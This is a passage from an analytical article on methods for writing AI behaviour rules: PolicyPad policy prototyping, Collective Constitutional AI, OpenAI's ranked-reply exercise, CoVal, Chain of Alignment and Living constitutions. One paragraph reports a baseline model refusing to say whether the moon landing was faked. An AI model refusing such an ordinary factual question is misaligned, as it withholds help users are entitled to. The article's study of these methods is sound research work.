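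These suggestions also drew on the experts' edits, so the ideas may be theirs even where the wording isn't, unless o4-mini misread the edits. The researchers could have checked this by marking which statements began as suggestions and asking the group afterwards whether each one expressed what they had meant.

### What the comparison leaves open

Both tools let a group draft together and immediately test the draft on a model. The difference between 40 and 10 therefore measures what PolicyPad adds with its scenarios, its heuristics and the features built around them. Because no group drafted without a model, the difference can't show whether live testing leads to better rules, which is the central claim of policy prototyping.

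The study provides some qualitative evidence for live testing. With both tools, the experts noticed faults in the replies, such as a verdict on whether a risk was "worth or not worth taking", and wrote rules against them. They could then see the replies improve. P19 said at the end of a session, "I see everything we've discussed being implemented". This shows that Llama followed the rules in the conversations the group tried, but not whether the group would have written worse rules without seeing the replies.

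The study also cannot separate the effects of PolicyPad's individual features. The heuristic about professional practice may account for much of the novelty. General documents such as the Model Spec contain little about how therapists or lawyers work, so a group told to draw on professional practice is likely to write things those documents lack. A facilitator could read the same heuristic aloud to a group using Google Docs. Half of the groups had already seen the heuristics before they used the baseline, which may have helped them there and narrowed the gap.

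Some of the participants and the facilitator also had ties to PolicyPad. Five of the ten mental-health experts had been in the workshops where clinicians helped to design it, so they may have been inclined to like it. They may also have reused ideas from the rules they wrote for OpenAI in 2024. Those rules were not in the comparison set, so a reused idea could still count as novel, although this could happen with either tool. Feng, who led the project, ran all eight sessions and asked follow-up questions when conversation flagged. The researchers chose this arrangement for consistency and acknowledge that a facilitator's style can influence the results. Someone with no stake in PolicyPad could have run the sessions just as consistently.

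Feng and colleagues note several other limitations. All but two participants were based in the United States, and the rules reflect American law and mental-health care. The researchers chose scenarios at random, but a developer with a particular worry, such as chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions, would do better to choose conversations about it. They tested the tool only with experts, though any small group could use it.

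The researchers' last reservation is about the rules for asking for key facts. A model can follow such a rule only if it notices what the user has left out. They point out that recent gains in reasoning had come mainly in fields with checkable answers, like mathematics and programming, and that it was unclear whether models had also become better at spotting a missing fact in a conversation. A group can write "ask for the jurisdiction" because it knows that jurisdiction matters, but it can't list every fact that might matter, so the policy depends on the model's judgement for the rest.

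## How the method compares with collecting public input for a constitution

Policy prototyping collects detailed rules from a few people who know a field. Collective Constitutional AI, a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, collected general principles from about a thousand members of the US public. Those participants could not test anything, but the group was large enough to estimate how widely people shared a view, while a group of three is too small for that.

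### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and location. They left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could write one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

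The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They then used the votes to place each participant on a two-dimensional map of opinion, and a clustering program divided the participants into two groups.

They ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which is the product of each group's estimated probability of agreeing. For a statement *s* and two groups A and B:

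GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | A, *s*) × *P*(agree | B, *s*)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 needed. Multiplying the two rates protects the smaller group. Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of group A but only half of group B agree with a statement. Then 80% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.475.

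The researchers chose the cut-off only so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They expected training to go more smoothly if the two were alike. The score also depends on how many groups the program finds. With four groups, a statement that 90% of each group accepted would score 0.66 and fall below the cut-off.

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using the company's.

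The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out necessary information. The two models did about equally well on MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%), and on the school maths problems of GSM8K (85.6% and 85.2%).

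None of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure it. Instead, they compared the models' answers to prompts they wrote to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but a few chosen prompts can't show how often the model follows its principles.

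Participants largely agreed with each other. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. This is probably partly because the statements were general, and few people oppose values such as respect. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle and still disagree on how a model should carry it out. They suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour and letting them discuss the principles, as policy prototyping does.

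### OpenAI's exercise with ranked replies

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on an exercise in which people judged replies instead of principles. It recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their choices and could also write criteria for a good reply.

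The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, and had the model rank the same replies. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the text. That training may have led it to rank some replies as people would, regardless of what the Spec says.

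OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and propose amendments, and it also used an automated process to search for disagreements and test new wording on the ranking model. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated process did not identify this preference. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and set others aside. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it concedes that it may have misinterpreted what they meant.

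Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a check in *CoVal*, a follow-up published in January 2026. They released about 15,000 of the criteria from the exercise and tested them with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Participants compared a popular reply with two rewrites, one that followed the crowd's criteria and one that aimed only at general quality. They preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs, so some of the mismatches between the scores and individual preferences probably come from people disagreeing with each other.

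The returning participants could judge replies that followed the group's criteria, but could not revise a criterion that had made a reply worse. The study did not test the amendments to the Model Spec.

| | Policy prototyping with PolicyPad | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Two to four professionals in each group | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
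| What they see | Conversations, the draft and the model's new replies | Statements by the researchers and other participants | Four replies to each prompt |
| How their input becomes rules | The group discusses and writes them | Researchers select and edit statements by vote | Researchers and a model infer amendments |
| Whether they can check the result | Yes, on a model with the draft in its prompt | No | Not the final proposals |
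| Who decides on adoption | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Feng and colleagues say that policy prototyping should complement the other methods, and the table supports this view. A survey can show that most people want a chatbot to be warm, but people have to test the rule for warmth to discover that it makes the model put four sentences of sympathy before a crisis hotline number.

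### Public goals and expert rules

Teddy Lee questioned whether clinicians should be the ones to choose a model's behaviour. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) address this problem by having the public set the goals and experts write the rules. Feng, Chen and Zhang, three of the four people who wrote the policy prototyping paper, worked on the project.

The argument is that someone who picks the best reply makes two judgements, one about what should happen to the user and one about which reply will bring that about. A member of the public may want a user in a health crisis to survive but choose a reply that makes survival less likely. Two people may also appear to disagree about values when they only expect different results from the same reply.

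The researchers tried this on three kinds of mental-health conversation, from factual questions to emergencies. About 300 members of the US public discussed which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into draft goals, seven mental-health experts edited them, and about 300 people voted on the edited versions. A goal needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the demographic group that supported it least. The final sets of goals had between 96% and 98% support.

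The experts then produced 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation, partly from GPT-4 drafts. One goal for emergencies was for the user to avoid impulsive actions. A matching rule was that the model should not offer unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave a partner.

To apply the rules at scale, the team had GPT-4o grade how well a reply followed each rule, and gave more weight to rules that the experts thought served the goals. On 65 replies, the scores had a correlation of 0.841 with the experts' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. An automated grader can apparently use such rules to judge replies much as experts do. The team did not follow any users, so it is unknown whether the replies lead them to avoid impulsive actions.

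The near-unanimous vote is also less impressive than it looks, because few people would vote against a user avoiding impulsive actions. Cases where two goals conflict are harder. Participants ranked the goals but didn't have to say how much of one they would give up for another. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for shared goals and leave conflicting ones to future work.

Still, the division of labour seems sensible, and a PolicyPad group could adopt it by putting the public's goals at the top of the document beside the heuristics. The experts would then test whether each rule served those goals. Slight evidence suggests that asking experts this is better than asking whether they like the rule. In Konya and colleagues' data, a rule's usefulness for scoring replies correlated weakly and negatively with experts' initial support for it (−0.17), and weakly and positively with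 their judgement of whether it served the goals (0.23). With so few rules and replies, either figure could be due to chance.

### Disagreement in small groups

Feng and colleagues present policy prototyping as a method for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect the differing values of many people instead of a single average. The PolicyPad sessions give limited support for this. Each group produced one text, and participants rarely challenged each other. Agreement among three colleagues under these conditions is weak evidence of what their profession thinks, and weaker evidence of what the model's users think.

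The mental-health experts disagreed about whether a model should act like a therapist. Some groups concluded that it could be a temporary solution for people waiting to see a professional, which can take a long time. The experts also disagreed about how much empathy the model should show. Some wanted it to give generic replies until it had properly assessed the user, while others wanted it to show more empathy as the user expressed more distress.

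The lawyers disagreed about whether a model should recommend legal action. Some thought it irresponsible for a model to draw any conclusion about what a user should do. Others had no objection, since lawyers' duties don't bind an AI system. In the team's earlier workshops, the legal experts had unanimously opposed such recommendations. A developer who consulted only that earlier group would have written a firm ban without learning that other lawyers disagreed.

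The two professions also disagreed about empathetic replies, which the mental-health experts considered essential and the lawyers found undesirable. The lawyers broadly agreed that a model should not act like a lawyer, but the mental-health experts were divided on whether it should ever imitate a professional. A developer could write separate rules for each field, but a single conversation can involve both. For example, a tenant who asks about an eviction notice and then says they can't go on needs legal and mental-health help.

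None of the groups set out to represent users. The clinicians knew that people wait a long time for therapy, but someone on a waiting list could say more about having only a chatbot to talk to, or having it send them back to the list.

Feng and colleagues reply that lived experience counts as expertise. They also propose repeating the sessions with many groups, including parents who worry about their children's AI companions and workers whose employers expect them to use AI. They would combine the results as some citizens' assemblies do, with local meetings feeding into regional or national ones, and they suggest using tools such as Polis, the platform used for Collective Constitutional AI. They think some disputes would shrink if a group tested scenarios written for those disputes. For example, clinicians who disagree about a therapist-like model in general might agree on when it is acceptable.

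Repeating the sessions would help, at least by showing how much the rules depend on who takes part. Combining the resulting rules is harder. If one group permits a therapist-like model for people on waiting lists and another forbids it, a vote will discard one of the rules, and a compromise may produce wording that neither group has tested. The combined policy would need to be drafted and tested again. The researchers proposed this process but did not try it.

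### Keeping the disagreement in the text

A group could also leave a dispute unresolved and write down both positions. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues propose this in *Living constitutions* (2026) for publicly run national AI models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose and contest provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them, marking each as settled, contested or underdetermined. "Underdetermined" means that the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

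A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing in the document, along with a record of who supported each and why. To prevent people from calling provisions contested to avoid hard decisions, the committee allows the label only if the disagreement remains after informed discussion, concerns values and not facts, and divides social groups rather than individuals.

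The dispute about therapist-like models shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Twenty-five minutes of drafting is hardly enough to show that a disagreement will last. A disagreement between two clinicians also reflects only their own views unless it follows a wider division, such as one between clinicians and people who can't get an appointment. A PolicyPad group could at least record the rule it rejected and the scenario that divided it, so a later group could take up the question.

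Beltoft and colleagues would leave the model's response to disagreement up to the people who train and deploy it, who could have it present several positions, follow the main version by default or hand the matter to a human. Presenting several positions may work for a political question, but it would be a poor way to answer someone in distress, so a safety rule usually needs a default even where experts disagree about it.

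The researchers tested their process only in a computer simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held half of the committee's seats, and the researchers assumed they were all honest. Under the most damaging attack, harmful provisions made up less than a tenth of the constitution in nearly all runs, as long as no more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats removed almost all of the remaining risk but left citizens with little power. The drop in risk follows largely from the assumption that developers are honest, which people who want outside input tend to doubt.

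### Cost, jobs and the power to adopt

Paying the experts is a small part of what policy prototyping requires. Each participant in the PolicyPad study received $150, for a total of $3,300. The larger part is preparing scenarios, finding professionals who are free at the same time and running the sessions, all of which a developer would have to repeat for every field. Feng and colleagues also think experts should stay involved over time, which a single session doesn't allow.

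They suggest that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association could host sessions at conferences, and that nonprofits or government AI institutes could help set the agenda. This would spread the cost, make the process less dependent on developers, and give more influence to professions with a stake in the outcome.

Professions have a stake in these rules because their members' jobs may be affected. A therapist who helps a model imitate good therapy may be helping to build a cheaper substitute. Feng and colleagues answer that policy prototyping gives experts a say in this, since they can write rules that steer the model away from imitating them, as several groups did. But users may have reason to worry about such rules, because "Refer the user to a therapist" can protect therapists from competition as well as protect a vulnerable person. The wording is the same either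 way, so a developer should ask users and experts from outside the profession to review such rules.

Feng and colleagues hope that experts will have influence, but they acknowledge that this depends on developers being willing to adopt outsiders' rules. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. When OpenAI described this process in March 2026, it named collective alignment, its work on public input, as one of the feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

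It is less clear what happened to the clinicians' rules from 2024. All the collaborators received the workshop data, but OpenAI's outputs were separate from the researchers', and Feng and colleagues don't report whether the company adopted any of the rules. In its August 2025 account, OpenAI listed expert input among its sources of guidance and said it needed more such input before making "more consequential changes". OpenAI doesn't trace any rule to the workshops in that account or in the one from March 2026.

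OpenAI told the public which kinds of proposal from the 2025 exercise it had adopted and which it had not. It could do the same for each rule that comes out of an expert session and give a reason for every rejection. The experts would then know whether a rule was rejected because it failed in testing, conflicted with another policy or did not win enough support inside the company.
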